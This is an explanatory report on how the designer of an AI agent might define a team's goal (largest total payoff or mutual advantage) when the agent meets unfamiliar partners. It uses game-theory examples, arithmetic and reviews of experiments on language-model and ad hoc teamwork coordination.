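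One can also estimate how much the players wanted for themselves. When the opponent claimed every disk, students in the second position lost 11.1, which is 20 per cent of about 55, so they had claimed disks worth about 53 per cent of the total value. In the first position they claimed about 51 per cent. By a similar calculation, the model claimed roughly 51 per cent in the first position and 57 per cent in the second. These nearly even claims could reflect a preference for mutual advantage, but both the students and the model may just have been following the layout, since the nearest-player rule would also give each side about half the value of these boards (own arithmetic).

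Changing the instructions had little effect on the larger model. When Aharon and colleagues told it to "be cooperative", which they defined as maximising the total payoff of both players, the total rose only from 60.6 to 62.0. When they told it to maximise its own payoff, the total fell to 58.8 and its own payoff fell from 28.5 to 27.3. A smaller model, GPT-oss-20B, was more sensitive. Its total was 47.3 without further instructions, 48.0 when told to maximise the total and 40.3 when told to maximise its own payoff (calculated here from the separate payoffs). The instruction to maximise the total gave neither model a basis for choosing how to divide the disks, because every undisputed division produces the same total.

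Newer models have overtaken the GPT-oss models, so these figures describe earlier systems. The students' choices were also fixed in advance, so they kept conceding disks to a rule that claimed every disk, which gave that rule the highest payoff of any first player in the table. People who could see what the rule was doing would probably stop conceding disks to it.

### What a designer may assume about a partner

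The designer can be fairly confident that a plan will fail if it requires a human stranger to accept a loss for the sake of the total. The trading experiment and the ordinary level of defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma both support this. She can be less confident that he will prefer an equal outcome when the totals are close, because the pie games that support this assumption involved small differences in payoff and their results have some rival explanations. She has little basis for a prediction if equality would greatly reduce the pair's total.

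The designer should also allow for a partner who does not reason as a team. By Sugden's estimate, about half of the players in the abstract games of Colman and colleagues did so, and only about a third of players returned a trade when they could have cheated. These figures come mostly from students, and the charity and poker stories show how much the setting can matter. If the partner knows he is dealing with a machine, the designer should expect less cooperation than these figures suggest, at least until she has tested her agent with the people who will use it.

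The evidence doesn't support a general assumption about which goal a language model will pursue. Success on the Bargaining Table shows that a model can avoid disputes, but it doesn't show whether the model would accept a lower total so that both sides gain, or give up mutual gain for a higher total. The deployer can also instruct the model to pursue a particular goal, and the designer of another agent may never see those instructions.

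If she can get access to the model, though, she can test it far more easily than she could test people. She can give it the choice between X and Y many times in each role, change the order and names of the options, and raise the payoffs at X until the model switches to X. She can then estimate how much total payoff it will give up for a more equal gain. She would have to repeat the test for a new version of the model or new instructions, since either could change the result.

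## Choosing a definition for an AI agent that does not know its partner's

An agent that works among strangers will meet people and systems that its designer could not test in advance, so its goal has to work with several kinds of partner. Before she compares goals, the designer should check whether the agent has any payoffs of its own.

### Whose gains count

Theories of team reasoning assume that every player cares how the game ends, but an AI agent may not. Suppose a delivery robot and a pedestrian meet in a narrow corridor. If the robot is indifferent between all outcomes, Karpus and Radzvilas's measure is undefined, and nothing passes Sugden's test, because an indifferent player can never get more than its maximin level. Maximizing total payoff still selects an outcome, but it is just the one that suits the pedestrian best, because the robot's payoff is the same in every outcome.

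The designer therefore has to decide whose gains the robot represents. If she gives the robot the pedestrian's payoffs, the two players have identical interests, total payoff and mutual advantage agree, and the robot always gives way. She could instead use the payoffs of the company that owns the robot. Suppose the company gets 1 and the pedestrian 3 if the pedestrian goes first, the company gets 4 and the pedestrian 1 if the robot does, and both get nothing if they block each other. The robot should now go first under total payoff, by 5 to 4, and under mutual advantage, by 1/3 to 1/4 (own arithmetic). In this example, switching from the pedestrian's payoffs to the company's reverses the answer under both definitions.

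The designer must also specify what each side gets if cooperation fails. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026), which translates game theory into reinforcement learning terms, notes that designers usually leave this fallback implicit. For the robot, it might be a blocked corridor, a detour or a call to a human operator. If a detour is worth 1 to the company, letting the pedestrian go first gains the company nothing over taking the detour.

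### When the definitions agree

Once every player has payoffs, the designer can compute which joint action each definition selects. If all the definitions select the same one, as in the stag hunt or the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, the agent can aim for it without knowing which definition its partner uses.

The agent still has to decide whether its partner will do its part. Suppose the partner cooperates with probability q in a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0. An agent that wants the largest total should cooperate at any q. An agent that wants the highest expected score on the mutual-advantage measure, counting gains from the maximin level of 1, should cooperate when q is above 1/3. If it must also expect more than it could secure alone, q has to be above 1/2 (own arithmetic). Definitions that select the same joint action can therefore require different levels of confidence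 in the partner, and the designer has to set that threshold separately.

### A game with two plans

The definitions disagree in the following game, as they did in the choice between X and Y.

| | Second player: A | Second player: B |
|---|---|---|
| First player: A | 10, 2 | 0, 0 |
| First player: B | 0, 0 | 5, 5 |

Plan A has the larger total payoff, 12 compared with 10, but plan B has the higher mutual advantage, 0.5 compared with 0.4, measured from a baseline of 0. Both plans pass Sugden's test (my own arithmetic).

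If one player aims for the largest total and the other for mutual advantage, they choose different options and get nothing, which is the worst result under either definition. So the agent has to consider what its partner will do. Let p be the probability that the partner aims for the largest total and so chooses A. An agent that judges by the total expects 12p from A and 10(1 − p) from B, so it should choose A when p is above 5/11, or about 0.45. An agent that judges by mutual advantage expects 0.4p from A and 0.5(1 − p) from B, so it should choose A when p is above 5/9, or about 0.56 (own arithmetic).

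The agent's own definition affects what it should do only when p is between those two values. Outside them, the choice depends on the partner's definition. If p is 0.3, for example, even an agent that wants the largest total should switch to B, because it expects a total of 7 from B and only 3.6 from insisting on A (own arithmetic).

An agent that knows nothing about its partner might set p at 1/2, which lies inside the band. This is true of any game of this kind in which two definitions rank the plans in opposite orders and a mismatch scores nothing, because the threshold is below 1/2 for a definition that prefers A and above 1/2 for one that prefers B. In this game, though, very little evidence moves p out of the band. Starting from 1/2, an observation 1.25 times as likely from one kind of partner as from the other is enough (own derivation).

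The band is narrow because the two plans score similarly under each definition. If plan A gave the second player 0.1 instead of 2, the plans' totals would be almost equal, but A would score only 0.02 on the mutual-advantage measure. The band would then run from about 0.50 to 0.96 (own arithmetic). The designer's choice of definition therefore matters most when one plan leaves a player with almost nothing.

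### Mismatches that do other damage

Partners with different definitions sometimes still end up with something. The table shows the payoffs, calculated for this report, when neither player knows the other's definition and each does its part of the plan it prefers.

| Game | Both want the largest total | Both want mutual advantage | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two plans | 10, 2 | 5, 5 | 0, 0 |
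| Lopsided Prisoner's Dilemma | 5, 0 | 2, 2 | 5, 0 if the first player wants the total; 2, 2 if the second does |
| Chicken | Any outcome, including 0, 0 | 4, 4 | 4, 4, or 10 for the player who wants the total and 1 for the other |

In the lopsided Prisoner's Dilemma, the second player should cooperate under either definition, so the first player's definition determines the outcome. The players' choices are compatible even if their definitions differ, but if the first wants the largest total and the second wants mutual advantage, the second loses everything in a plan he would have rejected. An agent in his position needs assurance about its partner before it cooperates.

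In Chicken, a player who wants mutual advantage yields, so she never collides unless she randomises. Two players who want the largest total can collide, and will do so about 5 per cent of the time even if both use the best odds. A player who wants the largest total can achieve a higher one with a partner who she knows wants mutual advantage, because she can hold firm while her partner yields. Their total is then 11, compared with an average of 8.64 when both players want the largest total (own arithmetic).

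Other kinds of mismatch arise when the players can divide a surplus in any proportion. The bargaining rule of Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky gives each player the same share of the most it could have got, so it closely resembles the mutual-advantage measure. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* applies the rule to a risk-neutral and a risk-averse agent who divide a pie, and each gets a utility of 0.618 out of a possible 1. That figure is consistent with a risk-averse agent whose utility is the square root of its slice, in which case the risk-neutral agent would get 0.618 of the pie and the risk-averse agent 0.382. Total utility would be highest if they got 0.75 and 0.25 instead.

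Suppose each agent claims the share its own definition gives it, and neither gets anything if the claims add up to more than the whole pie. If the risk-neutral agent wants the largest total and the other wants mutual advantage, they claim 0.75 and 0.382 and get nothing. If the definitions are swapped, they claim 0.618 and 0.25 and leave 13 per cent of the pie unclaimed (own arithmetic). *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) warns of this kind of clash between bargaining rules and concludes that agents should be able to resist exploitation without letting such differences end cooperation.

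### The closest experiment

No published study appears to test the choice between total payoff and mutual advantage for an agent that meets a stranger once. The closest is *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021), which trained agents separately and then paired them. In one repeated game, matching on the first option gave one agent 4 and the other 1, matching on the second gave each agent 2, and a mismatch gave both nothing. One method gave each agent a welfare function, which is another name for a team utility function. Some agents maximised the sum of payoffs, and others used a function that penalises inequality.

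Agents did slightly worse with a separately trained partner than with the one they had trained with, even when both used the same welfare function, and much worse when the functions differed. The same methods usually led separately trained agents to cooperate in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and in a coin-collecting game, where there is only one obvious way to cooperate. In a version of the coin game where the players gained unequally from cooperating, some agents punished a partner for trying to follow a different but impartial welfare function, because they treated this as defection.

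This is good evidence that different goals can prevent cooperation between agents all willing to cooperate. It does not test the mutual-advantage measure, which gives both options in the first game a score of 0.5 when gains count from 0 (own arithmetic). The agents also knew each other's payoffs and could learn over many rounds, and a designer cannot count on either condition.

### Fixing the goal in advance

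A designer who expects no information about the partner can give her agent a fixed rule. One candidate combines two definitions by choosing the outcome with the largest total payoff among those that pass the mutual-benefit test. The table compares its selections with those of the two rules it lies between (own arithmetic).

| Rule | Two plans | Lopsided Prisoner's Dilemma | Chicken | High Maximin |
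|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest total | A | First defects, second cooperates | One yields (tie) | (D, R) |
| Mutual advantage | B | Both cooperate | Both yield | (U, L) or (D, R), depending on the reference point |
| Largest total that passes the test | A | Both cooperate | Both yield | (U, L) |

Defining the team's goal as the largest total payoff suits agents that share an owner or a task score. It is dangerous among strangers, because the agent keeps cooperating with a selfish partner who is certain to defect. In the second position of the lopsided Prisoner's Dilemma, the agent would get its owner a payoff of 0 every time.

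Mutual advantage is a better rule for dealing with a stranger who has separate interests, because it never requires the partner to accept less than its maximin level. But it doesn't protect the agent from a partner who has other plans. An agent that cooperates in the Prisoner's Dilemma gets nothing from a defector, whichever definition led it to cooperate. Requiring assurance helps in the Prisoner's Dilemma but not in the two-plan game, where the partner may be willing to cooperate and still choose the other plan.

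The combined rule favors a large total without sacrificing either side to get it. Its weakness is that the test is strict. In High Maximin, the rule selects payoffs of 10 and 1 over payoffs of 9 and 10. The designer could relax the test to require only that nobody falls below her maximin level. The rule would then select (D, R), but in Chicken it would again select the outcomes in which only one player yields. The test also sets no minimum gain, so the rule ranks payoffs of 100 and 0.01 above payoffs of 5 and 5 (own arithmetic).

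### Following the partner

The two-plan game suggests that the agent should instead estimate what its partner will do and match it. Zhao, Simmons and Admoni (2022), in *Coordination With Humans Via Strategy Matching*, built such an agent for a simulated kitchen. They grouped recordings of human pairs by how the pairs divided and ordered the work, then trained a separate policy for each group. With a new person, the agent gave more weight to the policies that best predicted that person's recent actions, and chose the action with the most weighted support. In a study with 125 participants, teams with this agent performed better in two of five kitchens than teams with an agent trained on a single model of a human partner.

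Everyone in that study wanted to serve as much soup as possible, so the agent had to recognise how its partner worked rather than what its partner wanted. It could also watch its partner before adapting. In a one-off game the agent has only its prior, the probabilities it starts with, and *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2025) points out that researchers often neglect this prior. That paper assumes a class of possible payoff functions for the partners and borrows from methods that prepare an agent for the least favourable prior. In the two-plan game, a cautious agent that maximises the expected total it can guarantee chooses A with probability 5/11. This secures about 5.5 whatever the partner does, less than half the total from matching on A (own arithmetic).

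Sorting partners into those who want the highest total payoff and those who want mutual advantage may also be too crude. Stanley, Zhang and Lewis (2025), in *Inferring Hidden Motives*, asked people to predict how others would divide money in a series of two-option choices. The model that best explained their predictions starts with a probability distribution over another person's possible motives and updates it after each choice. It outperformed more than 15,000 models that put people into discrete types. An agent could do the same by estimating how much total payoff its partner would give up for a more equal result.

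Matching can fail in two ways that better estimates won't fix. If both agents try to match, they can still end up with different definitions, because their designers may have started from different priors. A flexible agent also rewards partners that refuse to adapt. Stastny and colleagues gave some agents a list of welfare functions instead of one. When such an agent noticed that its partner was following another function on the list, it drew again from its list, and it punished only behaviour that no listed function explained. Coordination then failed only when the two agents' lists did not overlap. But an agent that accepted either function followed the inequality-averse one whenever its partner accepted nothing else.

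A selfish partner can take advantage of this even if it holds no definition of the team's goal. In the two-plan game, the partner insists on A if it is the first player and on B if it is the second. In a single meeting the agent should still give way, since a payoff of 2 is better than nothing, but this hurts the agent later if others learn that it always gives way (own analysis).

### Asking first

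If the designer can let the agent communicate with its partner, the agent should ask which plan the partner intends to follow rather than which definition it uses. Two systems can both claim to seek mutual advantage yet measure gains from different baselines, while "plan A" leaves much less room for misunderstanding. In the two-plan game, a partner that says "A" and expects to be believed has no reason to choose the other plan. A promise to cooperate in the lopsided Prisoner's Dilemma is less reliable, because the first player gains if her partner believes it, whether or not she keeps it.

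A channel also makes a compromise possible. If the players toss a coin that both can see, and choose A on heads and B on tails, their expected payoffs are 7.5 and 3.5. The total is 11, only 1 below the maximum, and the mutual-advantage score is 0.7, compared with 0.5 from always choosing B (own arithmetic). Stastny and colleagues make a similar point about their own game, where a shared coin toss has the highest Nash product.

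Results from language models do not closely fit this reasoning. In *Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* (2025), communication consistently helped in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. It was much less reliable in Battle of the Sexes, where two players want to match but prefer different options. In that game, GPT-4o coordinated better without communication. The researchers ran fewer trials of it, and GPT-4o is now an old model, so a designer should test the communication channel with current systems before relying on it.

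An agent can also reveal too much by talking. *EnactToM* (2026), a benchmark for agents that act in simulated rooms, includes tasks where agents have both private objectives and a common one. Some agents damaged the shared plan for private gain, and others revealed their private objectives so early that partners could block them. An agent runs less of this risk by naming a plan than by explaining its payoffs.

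### Research on unfamiliar partners

Computer scientists call working with a partner one has not trained with "ad hoc teamwork" or "zero-shot coordination". Taylor-Davies, Bramley and Lucas (2026), in *Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals*, say that the vast majority of this research assumes a single reward that all teammates share. Under that assumption the two definitions almost always agree, so most researchers in the field have not needed to choose between them.

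Their own study relaxes the assumption. In one of its grid worlds, two agents can collect a reward by meeting in a corner, but each corner is worth 1 to some agents and nothing to others. An agent can also go to the centre alone for a reward of 0.2. It sees a noisy signal of its partner's goals and has to decide whether a joint effort is possible. Their method first learns how to pursue each goal by imitation, then which goal to pursue by trial and error, and it collected more reward than the methods they compared it with. But a corner that both agents want gives each of them 1, so it is best under every definition (own analysis). The study shows how an agent might learn when to form a team, but not what the team should aim for when its members gain unequally.

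An earlier theoretical paper, *On the Complexity of Learning to Cooperate with Populations* (Loftin, Bandyopadhyay and Çelikok, 2024), allows partners' interests to differ more freely. It studies repeated games in which each player knows only its own payoffs. It assumes that every member of a population does nearly as well as the best fixed action would have done against its partner's play, and that any two members together do nearly as well as in some Nash equilibrium that no other equilibrium beats for both players. These assumptions are not enough for a newcomer to cooperate with the population, because its members may rely on an arbitrary greeting, such as a sequence of opening moves that reveals their payoffs, and treat anyone who gets it wrong as an outsider.

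If each player has two actions and the greeting lasts five moves, 1,024 exchanges are possible (own arithmetic). Loftin and colleagues therefore let the newcomer observe members of the population playing each other. It imitates them through the greeting, then commits to a strategy against which a sensible partner will do about as well as before. This takes far fewer observations than learning to imitate the whole game. Good intentions and a well-chosen goal may thus not be enough if the agent doesn't know the population's customs.

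Their standard of success differs greatly from both definitions of a team's goal. They compare outcomes only with Nash equilibria, so mutual defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma counts as a success.

Research on language models has mostly measured whether they coordinate at all. The benchmark *The Collaboration Gap* (2025) tests whether they can work with unknown partners by talking to them. In *GT-HarmBench* (2026), models that could not communicate chose the same option in only 47 per cent of Battle of the Sexes cases, close to the 50 per cent expected if each had tossed a coin. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) reports differences between providers and generations of models, so one model's behaviour is a poor guide to another's. Its version of Battle of the Sexes gives payoffs of 10 and 7 for matching on one option and 7 and 10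 for matching on the other, so the two options tie on both total payoff and the measure of mutual advantage (own arithmetic).

### Scoring a policy

Even a researcher testing the choice directly would have to decide what counts as a good result. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (2023) notes that the collective good may mean the sum of rewards or the reward of the worst-off agent. In the two-plan game, matching on A gives the higher sum, while matching on B gives the worst-off agent a higher reward. A test that scores results by total payoff would therefore tend to favor total payoff as the definition of the team's goal.

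*Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difficulty. It scores a pair of players 0 for doing as well as the worst symmetric equilibrium and 1 for reaching the highest joint payoff. If the equilibrium in which both players randomise were the baseline in the two-plan game, matching on A would score 1 and matching on B only 0.72 (own arithmetic). A pair that reliably matched on B, the more equal plan, could therefore get the same score as a pair that sometimes failed to match.

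Stastny and colleagues avoid this by scoring each outcome with whichever welfare function on their list gives it the highest score. Both plans then get full marks. They also get full marks under the measure of success that Loftin and colleagues use, which requires only that the partner get as much as in the efficient equilibrium that is worst for it (own arithmetic). These scores are fairer to agents with different goals, but they can't help a designer choose between the goals. She would do better to record each side's payoffs separately, and how often mismatches occur, and apply the definitions afterwards.

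### Signs of a wrong choice

An agent with an unsuitable goal can do very well in tests if its only partners are copies of itself. Two agents that maximize the total payoff will always match on A in the two-plan game, but either one will get nothing with a partner that always chooses B. Sinishaw and colleagues paired each language model only with a copy of itself, and told it so. Gemini 3.5 Flash reached the highest joint payoff in five of seven kinds of two-player game, but this doesn't show how it would do with an unfamiliar partner.

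Poor results with strangers may have a different cause. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) explains that agents trained together adapt to each other's habits and can fail with a separately trained partner even when everyone shares one reward. Aharon and colleagues also found that language models from the same family coordinate better because their answers vary less. To separate these causes, the designer can test her agent with strangers in games where the definitions agree and in games where they don't. If the agent does badly in both, the problem is probably its habits or its labels for the options. If it does badly only where the definitions disagree, she has reason to suspect the goal.

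Partners who stop cooperating are another warning sign. Karpus and Radzvilas suggest that someone who starts out using team reasoning may soon switch to individual reasoning after meeting a defector. A partner who loses out under a total-payoff plan may see little difference between the agent and a defector, even though the agent is doing its best for the pair. The designer should therefore track partners' cooperation over time, separately for each position in the game. If cooperation falls mainly among partners whose payoffs are below their maximin levels, the agent's plans require too much sacrifice from them.

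Too much flexibility shows up as steady cooperation in which the partner nearly always gets its preferred plan. An agent may also pursue joint goals about equally often whether or not its partner shares them. Taylor-Davies and colleagues call this over-collaborative, and an average score can hide it if most partners in the test want the same thing as the agent.
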